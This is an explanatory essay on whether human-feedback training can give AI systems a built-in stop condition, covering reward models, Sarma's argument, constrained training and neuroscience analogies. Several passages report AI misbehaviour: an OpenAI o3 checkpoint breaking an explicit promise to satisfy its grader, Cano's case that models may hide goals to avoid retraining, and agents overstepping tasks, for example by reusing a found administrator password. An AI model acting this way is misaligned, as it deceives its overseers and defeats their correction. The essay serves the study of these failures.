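# Whether human feedback alone can make an AI system safe when nothing inside it tells it to stop

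## Human feedback, stop conditions and internal cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model so that its outputs score well on a learned prediction of human ratings. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the usual way to turn a language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Whether it can also make a system stop when it should is disputed.

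A person eating dinner loses appetite with each mouthful and stops when full, without anyone else having to step in. A program told to raise a number has no such stopping point, because a higher number is always better and nothing in the instruction marks where going further becomes pointless or harmful. Human feedback training also works by raising a number, so the systems it produces appear, in theory, to resemble the program more than the diner. How closely they resemble it depends on what the number is and when it is being raised.

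### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that later systems built on. The model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. As the paper points out, predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions, so the model needs more training. OpenAI then had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, and trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

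A contractor then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

The pairs serve to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single number. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

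P(rater prefers response A to response B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The formula uses only the gaps, so adding 1,000 to every score would fit the ratings equally well. The OpenAI team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

When raters compare two answers, they record which one they prefer, but not whether the worse one was already good enough. The resulting scale therefore has no point that means "sufficient". Raters can still show that an answer should have ended sooner by ranking the shorter one higher, but brevity then becomes one more thing that raises the score.

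In the last step the model, now called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- x is a prompt, y is the response that the policy gives to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response.
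- E means the average, over many prompts and many responses.
- π_ref is the starting model, usually the one that imitated the demonstrations, kept frozen for comparison.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed.
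- β is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets how much reward a given amount of movement must earn to be worthwhile.

The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. This is how over-optimisation begins, with the score rising while the result gets worse.

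In one sense, the penalty does act as a brake, because the objective has a definite best policy. Under that policy, the odds between two responses are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap in reward / β). With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.5, the higher-reward response becomes about seven times likelier relative to the other. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. In both cases, once the model reaches the best policy, further change doesn't improve the objective.

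But this penalty limits how far training moves the model, and it is no longer computed once training ends. The finished model can work on a task for an hour without any penalty growing as it works. InstructGPT's training did not raise this issue because each episode consisted of one prompt and one response, after which the environment gave a reward and the episode ended. The model never had to decide whether to take another action in the world.

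### Done, enough, and must not

A stop condition is a state or event that makes a system end or pause what it is doing. Discussions of AI safety often conflate several kinds. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is booking a flight. It may stop because it has bought the ticket and finished the task. It may stop comparing fares after the twentieth because it has seen enough and another search isn't worth the trouble. Or it may stop at a page where it can only continue by using a stranger's credit card, which it must not do. An agent could be very good at recognising a completed purchase but very bad at recognising when to stop in the other two cases.

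A stop condition can be inside or outside the system. It is inside, and counts as a built-in brake, if it is part of the agent's own goals, search or architecture and works without a person having to act.

To stop because "the task is done", an agent must apply its own test of completion and halt when the test is passed. Language models have a simple version of this: they can produce a special marker that ends the response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for software developers, lists seven reasons why a response from its model Claude may have ended. They include natural completion, reaching a length limit set by the developer, and filling the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. The output stops in every case, but only natural completion has anything to do with the task being done.

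Anthropic's *Loop engineering* defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until they meet a stop condition. In the simplest loop, Claude judges whether it has finished. In a goal-based loop, the user writes down what "done" means. Whenever Claude tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks that condition and sends Claude back to work until it meets the goal or reaches a maximum number of turns. This outside check is partly there to keep the agent from stopping too early.

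Ratings have some influence on this kind of stopping. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than the untuned model did. But ratings can also discourage stopping. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short. A model trained on such ratings would learn to keep writing even when it has no more accurate information to give.

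"Enough has been had" is about an amount, and it can apply while the task is still unfinished, as when someone goes to bed with half the dishes unwashed. For this stop condition to be internal, the system must track some quantity, and its own objective must stop improving once that quantity reaches a certain level. A bounded goal, which the agent can fully meet, has this property. So does a set point, such as a thermostat's, which is a target level where both too little and too much count as bad. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), a proposal for learning agents that regulate an internal state, uses the usual formula, in which the agent's deficit is half the squared distance between its present state and its target state. Overshooting by 3 is then as bad as falling short by 3, whereas a reward score that is 3 higher is better.

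Anthropic recommends the instruction "stop after 5 tries" for goal-based loops. This is a sensible limit on cost, but it is outside the agent's goal, and nothing in that goal makes a fifth try less worthwhile than the first.

The hardest case is "this must not be done", since people disagree about what would count as having it inside. A model that has learnt to refuse certain requests can refuse them without a person's help, and the tendency is stored in its weights, so it is inside the model in the ordinary sense. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) sets a stricter test. The trigger must be the detection that a boundary is under threat, with no comparison of expected rewards, and it must interrupt the process directly. A trained refusal fails this test because it is a strong preference that a stronger one could in principle outweigh. A separate filter that blocks forbidden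 outputs also fails, and Sarma classes such filters as external management.

When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. This founding version of the method did not try very hard to teach prohibitions, so weak refusals in a model trained this way would be little evidence of the limits of human feedback.

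### A cost that the system registers

Unlike a turn limit, fullness, tiredness and pain build up as an animal continues an activity, and they change what it does next. The general name for this is internal cost registration, which means that the system itself produces a running signal that continuing is costly or harmful, and that this signal affects what the system does next.

The definition excludes the electricity bill for running a model, which has no effect on the model's next step. It also excludes a rater's low score, which comes from outside after the response is over and changes only how a later version behaves, and the β penalty, which belongs to the training program. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does meet the definition, though few people think it suffers.

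That example also shows why the definition is about function and leaves open whether the system feels anything. Engineers who propose such signals sometimes use words for feelings, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun did in a 2022 design for autonomous machines that includes an "intrinsic cost" module. The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes the relevant passage. For a robot, LeCun writes of "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", in quotation marks, to refer to measurements of such things as excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. One can ask whether such a module would make a robot safer without first settling whether the robot would feel anything.

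A system can register an internal cost without stopping. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, an internal variable named "stress" rises when the agent's policy is going wrong, and the agent then learns faster. This signal meets the definition of internal cost registration, but it doesn't halt anything. A system can also stop without registering a cost, as when a language model's end marker ends its response. Even when a system does register costs, they may not include harm to other people. A robot could closely monitor the battery it needs for its work but have no sensor to detect that it is crushing a bystander's foot.

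The definition also does not require an engineer to have written the signal in. Training on ratings might produce a similar signal in a network's internal activations if networks that tracked the harm of continuing got better scores. The standard training method does not deliberately add such a signal, and experiments are needed to find out whether one appears anyway.

### What "alone" means

Human feedback acts alone here when the system has no bounded goal, no special architecture for stopping, and no outside limit beyond its training on ratings. The β penalty and the end marker are part of the standard training method and do not violate this condition. The demonstrations are harder to classify because every answer a contractor writes ends somewhere, so a model can learn a good deal about ending by imitation before any rater compares answers. That learning should not be attributed to the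 ratings.

Developers rarely deploy a system built this way. Anthropic's loops have turn limits and evaluators, and its API has length limits. Training has changed too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the method together with post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pre-training. Liu and colleagues review methods that use ratings from other AI models or rewards for results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback has improved language models but judge it "deeply insufficient" as a means to AI safety, and want it to be part of a wider design that includes institutions and the setting in which a model is used.

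The question matters even if almost nobody relies on feedback alone, because most outside limits are crude. A five-turn limit still allows five harmful turns, and a length limit cuts off a warning as readily as a threat. Telling a harmless sixth step from a harmful second one requires some understanding of what the step does, and in systems like these the trained model must make much of that distinction. We therefore need to find out what feedback contributes to stopping, apart from the other safeguards.

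There are four main positions on whether human feedback can give an AI system a stop condition. Sarma holds that it cannot, because training converts every boundary into a weight within a single score. A second view is that a stop condition must be an internal cost that the system bears while it acts, as an animal bears hunger or exhaustion. Defenders of feedback answer that raters can reward stopping as they reward anything else, so a model can learn when to finish, ask or refuse. The fourth position is that designers should limit the agent's goals or its search, so that past some point it has nothing more to gain. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), however, agents given a capped satiation signal relieved their needs and left the task unsolved.

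## The argument that training from outside cannot create a brake

Sarma's position is the broadest of the four because it rules out creating a built-in brake through outside training, no matter how careful the raters are or how large the model is. Sarma presents it as a proof, so one false premise is enough to make it fail, even if the conclusion is true of every model now in use.

### Two conditions for following a norm

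Sarma begins with the difference between following a norm and merely behaving in line with one. A witness in court and a recording of the testimony can produce the same words, but only the witness answers to a norm about telling the truth. The argument then has four steps:

1. A system follows norms only if it meets two conditions. It must hold some boundaries as non-negotiable, so that nothing else can outweigh them ("incommensurability"). It must also have an alarm that suspends its processing when something threatens a boundary, without first working out whether stopping is worthwhile ("apophatic responsiveness", from a Greek word for denial).
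2. Reward training turns every value into part of a single number, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, needs one number to improve.
3. A system trained this way always goes for the highest-scoring output.
4. Other values can outweigh any value inside a single number, which rules out the first condition. A system that always goes for the highest score never simply halts, which rules out the second.

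Sarma illustrates the second step with a system that gets 100 points for accuracy and 10 for pleasing the user. It will give up accuracy once doing so gains 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. On the third step, language models choose their words partly at random, so they don't always take the top-scoring option. Sarma replies that the system may randomly choose a worse word, but it still never stops on the grounds that continuing is impermissible.

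In the appendices, Sarma answers nine objections, including the objection that a model which behaves exactly like a norm-follower should count as one. Sarma replies that imitation breaks down in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and cites *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court case in which lawyers relied on citations that a chatbot had made up. A model that had patchy knowledge and tended to guess would make the same mistake, so the case is consistent with Sarma's argument but doesn't favour it over more ordinary explanations.

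Another objection is that the missing capacity might emerge in larger models, as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not themselves liquid. Sarma replies that a boundary nothing can outweigh contradicts a single scale of value, whereas nothing about molecules contradicts liquidity. Sarma also denies that the human and the model can jointly supply the capacity, comparing the model to a microscope that contributes to a diagnosis for which the physician alone is answerable. Sarma does allow that future designs might add a component that doesn't optimise anything. These replies are reasonable if the second and third steps correctly describe the finished model, but they do little to show that the steps are correct.

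### An alarm that does not deliberate

Sarma defends the second condition, which excludes reasoning from the safety decision, with a regress argument. Any physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing capacity, so it will eventually fail under load, and something has to detect the failure. If a monitor relies on reasoning to do this, it draws on the same capacity that is failing. A second monitor must then check the first, a third must check the second, and so on.

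If an autopilot's processor overheats and starts making arithmetic errors, and the only check on its reliability is another calculation on the same processor, the errors can spoil the check too. The autopilot would then pass the check and keep flying. A thermal switch that cuts out the autopilot at a fixed temperature avoids this because it calculates nothing. Sarma's own examples are a watchdog timer, which is a circuit that resets a computer when its main program hangs, and a hand that jerks back from a hot stove. The watchdog is only an analogy, because it sits outside the software it monitors, and Sarma wants the alarm to be part of the agent.

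The regress shows only that a check should not depend on the part it is checking, which is less than Sarma concludes from it. A second processor that reasons about the first would meet that requirement, and so would a separate model with its own inputs. The second processor could fail, but so could the thermal switch, since a simple mechanism is not necessarily reliable.

Such an alarm could easily sense temperature, but recognising a made-up citation or a drug that is dangerous for one particular patient takes knowledge and inference, which Sarma wants to keep out of the alarm. A reflex can stop a process quickly once something has recognised the danger, but recognising the danger is the hard part for most of the norms Sarma discusses.

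Sarma offers no experiments to show that people have an alarm of this kind, and argues that the regress makes such experiments unnecessary. Sarma also accepts that outside observation can show that a system lacks the alarm but can never confirm that it has one. An engineer who tried to build one could not know whether the attempt had worked.

### What a penalty buys

The first condition has more mathematical support. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task, loses 100 points if it breaches a boundary, and maximises its expected score. At a 0.1% risk of a breach, the expected loss is 0.1 points, which is less than the 1 point for finishing, so the agent proceeds. If the developers raise the penalty to 10,000 points, the expected loss becomes 10 points and the agent stops. But on a task with a 0.001% risk, the expected loss is again 0.1 points, and the agent proceeds.

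The agent proceeds whenever the risk is below the task's value divided by the penalty. Raising the penalty lowered this break-even risk from 1% to 0.01%, but no finite penalty would bring it to zero. The break-even risk also rises with the task's value. For a task worth 5,000 points, the agent would accept any risk below 50%, even with the larger penalty.

Changing the reward values would not help. The "reward hypothesis" is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true, which include the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. One of them, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Here A is finishing the task safely, B is doing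 nothing and C is a breach. Somebody who would refuse every such gamble, however small the chance of C, violates the axiom, and no single reward can represent their preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that rewards can encode only goals whose values can all be compared on a common scale. Sarma's second step is therefore well supported as a claim about reward functions.

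A reward can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result by Hausner, which shows that without the continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers, ordered the way a dictionary orders words. The first number could measure safety and the second task performance, which would then matter only when two options are equally safe. The paper identifies a simple condition under which preferences need a reward with two entries, and shows that the best policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies for ordinary rewards.

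Sarma dismisses dictionary ordering on the grounds that the agent must at some point stop pursuing the first value and turn to the second, and that this point reveals what the first value is worth. The objection is fair for versions with some slack, where the agent can move on once it is "safe enough", but wrong about the strict version, in which no amount of task performance can make up for even the smallest difference in safety.

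The strict version has a different problem, because every real action carries some risk. Even sending an email has a tiny chance of setting off a disaster. A rule against any risk forbids every action, and it may forbid inaction too, if the agent's job is to watch over a patient. An agent that ranks its options strictly by safety can still choose, but it will pick the least risky option even if the difference is one in a trillion, so the task will almost never affect its choice. To make such an agent useful, its designers must decide what risk is small enough to ignore, which means setting a threshold again.

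A threshold is still better than a penalty in one respect, because it stays the same however much a task is worth. If the designers set it at a 0.01% risk, the agent will behave just like the one with the 10,000-point penalty as long as tasks are worth 1 point. When a task is worth 5,000 points, the penalised agent will accept a risk of nearly 50%, while the agent with the threshold will still stop at 0.01%. This consistency is much of what people want from a boundary, and it doesn't require zero tolerance. But small risks add up, and an agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each at the limit, has about a 63% chance of at least one breach. The designers therefore need to cap the total risk as well, or the agent could complete a dangerous job in small steps that each stay within the limit.

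Developers can also train towards a threshold. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, use a small example to show how fixed penalties can fail. The goal is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, the right answer is 30 degrees. Adding a fixed multiple of sin x to the objective as a penalty never produces that answer. Any multiple below 1 leads to 90 degrees, which exceeds the limit, and any multiple above 1 leads to 0 degrees, which is far more cautious than necessary.

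Ramirez and colleagues instead let the multiple change during training. It rises while the solution violates the limit and falls when there is room to spare. With enough damping, this method found the right answer at every limit they tried. Sarma's assertion that "no variant of gradient descent" can keep a value out of the trade-off is therefore too strong. Developers can set a level that training must reach, and good results on other measures do not make up for missing it. But Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data. Like the β penalty, the adjustable multiple works only during training.

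### Feedback comes before the work

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about agents that act beyond their task bases a separate argument on this gap between training and use. It draws on active inference, a theory in neuroscience on which a creature can deal with a mismatch between what it expects and what it finds by either revising its expectations or changing its surroundings. Feedback changes a model's weights before a session starts, at a time the developer chooses, and the weights stay fixed during the session. According to the post, an agent that runs into an obstacle therefore cannot adapt to it and can only act on it.

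The author allows for one partial exception. A model's context window keeps a record of its work, so the model can take a failed attempt into account. But an instruction to stop is only one item in that text, and its influence weakens as the text grows. Whatever the model has found also stays available for use. If it comes across an administrator's password while fixing a bug, the password is still there afterward, and nothing marks it as off limits.

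The author expects trouble when a capable model has a difficult task and a rich set of tools, and predicts that, under the same restrictions, agents with more tools and longer contexts will take more actions that nobody asked for. Researchers could test this directly, but there is little evidence so far. When the software company Vercel replaced an agent's 16 specialised tools with a single general one, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, but success rate measures whether an agent completes its tasks, and we can infer little from it about overstepping.

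The timing argument rests on the fact that the weights of an ordinary deployed model don't change as it works. The model can still stop, because fixed weights can hold a conditional rule, such as "if access is denied, report back", and reporting back is one of the actions open to the agent. In the same way, a thermostat set in October still turns the heating off in January. Sarma's alarm would also need to be in place beforehand, because pressure in the moment must not be able to change it. The timing argument does show that no rater is there to correct the model when it meets the obstacle. Anything that feedback contributes must therefore already be in the weights, and it must fit a situation that the raters may never have seen.

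### What training optimises and what the network does

The weakest part of Sarma's proof is the third step, that a trained system always goes for the highest score. According to one of the appendices, the result holds for any system whose changes of state are "exhaustively determined by maximizing an objective function". That describes the training process fairly well, but not the finished model. To produce the next word, the model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every word it knows. The reward model plays no part in this. A developer can make the model pick the most probable word every time, but that word may not be the one that would earn the most reward. The model's options also include the marker that ends the response, so it can always halt.

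The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the general point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the tendencies that produced the rewarded actions. Turner's example is an AI system that learns to put trash in a trash can because a person presses a reward button whenever it does so. When the person presses the button, the network is processing trash, so training strengthens its tendencies to spot trash and pick it up. Even if the system later learns what the button does, it has no particular tendency to go after the button, because no such tendency produced the actions that earned reward.

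Turner disputes the obvious reply that training, by selecting networks for high reward, must produce networks that seek high reward. The same reasoning would imply that evolution, by selecting animals for spreading their genes, produced animals that aim to spread their genes, which it did not. Selection also can't distinguish between things that always occur together. If a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reward.

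Sarma makes the same point about evolution in reply to a different objection. People also chase wealth and status and are products of an optimising process, so the argument might seem to show that they cannot follow norms either. Sarma answers that evolution selected for fitness but left behind mechanisms that run by their own logic, including those in the prefrontal cortex that let a person override an impulse. This answer is good, but it undermines the third step. If selection for fitness can leave a brake in a brain, Sarma needs to explain why selection for reward cannot leave one in a network. The reason given is that optimisation does not fully determine what a human does, but it is still in dispute whether it fully determines what a trained network does.

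Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust a model's tendencies directly in response to reward, including PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pre-trained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so a tendency to reason about them may exist early enough for further training to strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. The writer gwern, cited in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

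*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside the model that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. Reward-seeking does well under this selection, but so can a combination of narrow drives and rules, which may include flat prohibitions such as never cheating in code when a certain signal is present.

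They doubt that training on very varied tasks would leave such a patchwork intact. Narrow rules are of little use in a new environment, so training strengthens more general drives instead. If the reward is flawed, training also favours patterns that exploit the flaw over a rule the developers intended. But models rarely end up doing everything that would have earned reward, partly because training can only strengthen behaviour the model has tried. On this account, a trained network may well contain a real prohibition, and whether it does depends on the details of its training.

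In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a test of what trained networks pursue. A model that pursues honesty and a model that pursues its grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other, the roles were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise in order to finish.

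The models were checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers had also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party each time in a set of short programming tasks.

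The late checkpoint closely resembles the system Sarma describes, since it abandoned its honesty boundary when the grader seemed to favour something else. The earlier checkpoint is harder for Sarma to explain. It came from the same training run, with all its values already reduced to one number, but the gap between its two figures was 16 percentage points, compared with 78 later. If the mathematics of reward made boundary-trading inevitable, it should not have taken so much training to develop. The result is limited as evidence about human feedback because the run had no safety training and the grader in the documents was an automated code checker rather than human raters. The result doesn't refute Turner either, because the grader seemed to reward finishing the task, while Turner's "reward optimizer" would choose reward even with the task left undone.

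Cano, in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, reaches a conclusion close to Sarma's from the opposite premise. Cano argues that training may produce an internal goal that differs from the reward, and that the system may then learn to hide this goal because showing it would lead to retraining. Reward would then govern only the system's outward behavior, whereas Sarma holds that it governs everything the system does. The two premises cannot both be true of the same network, but either would be a reason not to rely on feedback alone.

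### What survives of the argument

Sarma can still claim that reward training does not guarantee a brake. Maximising a single number never makes a boundary absolute, and developers cannot infer that a model will respect a boundary from the heavy penalty for crossing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training has nonetheless left a working brake in a given network.

In one sense, no standard language model has an absolute boundary, for a reason that also has little to do with reward. The model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so no response is strictly impossible, before or after training. Training on human feedback makes bad responses rarer but not impossible. If β is 0.5 and a forbidden response scores 10 points below a refusal, ideal training would divide the odds of the forbidden response by about 500 million.

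Most people would accept one chance in 500 million as a boundary if the figure were reliable, but it depends on the reward model scoring the response correctly and the trained model having fully learnt the lesson. Neither is assured for a prompt unlike those in training. Sarma similarly attributes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses, to new wording that shifts the model's preference from refusing to complying.

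Philosophers disagree about whether a strong preference of this kind could amount to following a norm. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that commitments come in degrees and that feedback training can produce limited but genuine ones. The paper's test is whether a system keeps doing as well as its resources allow when its constraints change. GPT-3 often agreed when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, while GPT-4 kept answering 6. Image generators did worse. When asked for a room with no elephant, many included one, apologised when told of the mistake, and then repeated it.

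Fleig-Goldstein accepts that this view draws no sharp line, and that a toaster resourceful enough to order its own bread would therefore count as committed to making toast. Sarma would describe GPT-4's steadiness as mimicry. A developer deciding whether to give an agent access to a payment system doesn't need to settle that dispute. The developer can at least use Fleig-Goldstein's approach to decide what to measure, because it describes a commitment by the conditions under which the commitment fails.

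## The argument from pain, hunger and exhaustion

Much of what neurologists know about how people stop themselves comes from patients who fail to. Some can explain why a choice is bad and then make it anyway. Some children who can't feel pain bite off the tips of their own tongues. These patients have normal intelligence and other people to correct them, but they still harm themselves. Such cases are the best support for the view that a system needs an internal brake that makes continuing bad for the system itself.

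### Knowing better and choosing worse

A patient known as E.V.R. had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he had perfect scores on a standard test of flexible problem-solving and handled ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people when someone described them to him. But in everyday life his decisions repeatedly turned out badly, and he did not learn from them.

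The team devised a card game to study the problem in the laboratory. Each player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but some cards in each deck also carry a penalty. Ten cards from a high-paying deck bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, while ten from a low-paying deck bring in $500 and cost $250. Over the whole game, a player would lose $2,500, more than the loan, by drawing only from the high-paying decks and would gain $2,500 by drawing only from the other two.

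The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, favoured the high-paying ones at first, then moved to the low-paying ones. E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage kept going back to the high-paying decks. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, even though several had poor memories. E.V.R. played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, and did no better, while healthy players improved with practice.

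The patients did react to losing money. After a large penalty they avoided that deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but then returned to it. When the researchers reversed the game so that penalties came immediately and rewards came later, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did. Bechara and colleagues concluded that these patients respond to immediate outcomes and are insensitive to later ones, good or bad.

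*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) attributes this to a missing signal. When a healthy person considers an option, the brain reactivates the bodily state from similar past situations, such as a tightening stomach. This "somatic marker" tags the option as good or bad, so the person can reject it without working through every consequence. To look for such signals, the researchers measured tiny changes in sweating during the card game. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more in the seconds before picking from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. The patients responded normally after losing money but showed no response before picking.

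*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) tested whether healthy players were reacting to knowledge of which decks were bad, by interrupting the game to ask players what they knew. Healthy players showed the warning response and began to prefer the good decks before they could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. Several patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose them. If a person can do that, a model's correct answers about what it should avoid are weak evidence that it will avoid it.

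It is less clear from the experiments whether the signal has to come from the body. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, lose the nerves that control responses such as sweating, yet they played the card game as well as healthy people. Damasio had already allowed for this with an "as if" loop, in which the brain produces the pattern of a bodily state without involving the body. The loop reconciles his hypothesis with the result, but it weakens the case that a body is necessary, because if the brain's imitation of a bodily state is enough, a variable in a computer program might be too.

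The patients may instead have lost because they had trouble dropping a learnt preference. The bad decks look best at first, so such a patient would do badly even with every bodily signal intact. Later work found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, another frontal region, also impairs play, although the original comparison group included people with such damage.

In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities, abnormal bodily responses to punishment and severely impaired social behaviour, and attempts to change their behaviour had failed. They are a close human parallel to the claim that outside feedback cannot create an internal signal to stop, since both received such feedback throughout childhood.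 But the damage may have taken away their ability to learn from correction, a deficit that language models do not have, since training on ratings does change their behaviour.

### Children who feel no pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) begins with a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died on his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof, before the researchers could examine him. They then studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All six had a fault in a gene for a sodium channel that is common in pain-sensing nerves, and the faulty channels carried no measurable current in laboratory cells.

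The children felt no pain, but they could feel touch, pressure and warmth, and their intelligence was normal. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that were noticed only because the child limped without pain or was not using a limb. The older ones had learnt from other people which events should hurt and how to react, and they acted as if in pain after football tackles. Critics of feedback training expect a language model to learn outward behaviour in the same way, without acquiring the internal signal that normally produces it.

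Teaching can partly make up for the absence of pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. By the age of five she had stopped, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. But when she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and took weeks to find the fracture. Her parents could teach her to stop biting because they could see the injuries, but no one could teach her to rest a foot they didn't know was broken.

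Pain's advantage is therefore clearest for harms that no one has foreseen or noticed. Human raters have the same limitation as the girl's parents and doctors, since they can mark down only what they recognise as harmful.

Close supervision can make up for some of the protection that pain would otherwise provide. In a related disorder, people can neither feel pain nor sweat normally. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, almost 20% of affected children once died before the age of three, but early diagnosis and vigilant care have since considerably improved their chances of survival. Overheating can also kill these children, so the old death rate does not measure only the danger of being unable to feel pain.

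### Endless loops

The neuroscientist Anil Seth extends the argument from injury to endless repetition. His Freethink essay, *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops*, opens with an automated jet bridge at Madrid airport that repeatedly approaches an aircraft, withdraws and tries again until a worker steps in. Having the bridge monitor its own performance would only start the regress that Sarma describes, in which every monitor needs another. Seth points out that people can manage only about three levels of thinking about their own thinking, so they must escape loops some other way.

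Seth's explanation is that living things are bound to time. An algorithm is the same sequence of steps whether a microsecond or a million years passes between them. A living body decays unless it keeps using energy to maintain itself, so it can't repeat a useless action forever. Seth thinks this constant pressure helps an animal recognise what is relevant and pushes it to find something that works. The hypothesis also gives a role to consciousness, which Seth regards as closely tied to the drive to stay alive.

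The essay cites Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof limits what anyone can predict about programs, but people can still stop them. A counter that halts the jet bridge after 20 attempts ends the loop without knowing whether attempt 21 would have worked, and it doesn't need a metabolism to do this. Seth could answer that the passengers would still be stuck on the plane, whereas the worker saw what was wrong and fixed it. That is a good point about intelligence, but for safety it may be enough that the machine stops and calls someone. A counter still can't distinguish a hopeless loop from a hard task that is nearly finished.

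People also get stuck in loops. Seth lists repetitive behaviour after frontal-lobe damage, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction, and argues that they support the theory because they are disturbances of normal brain function. But someone who has washed their hands 60 times today is as alive as anyone else, and is ageing just as fast. If a disturbance in the brain can trap a living person in a loop, then people normally get out because their brain circuits are healthy, not because they are alive. To defend the theory, Seth would need to show that only a living thing can have circuits that work this way.

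### Vulnerability as a reason to care

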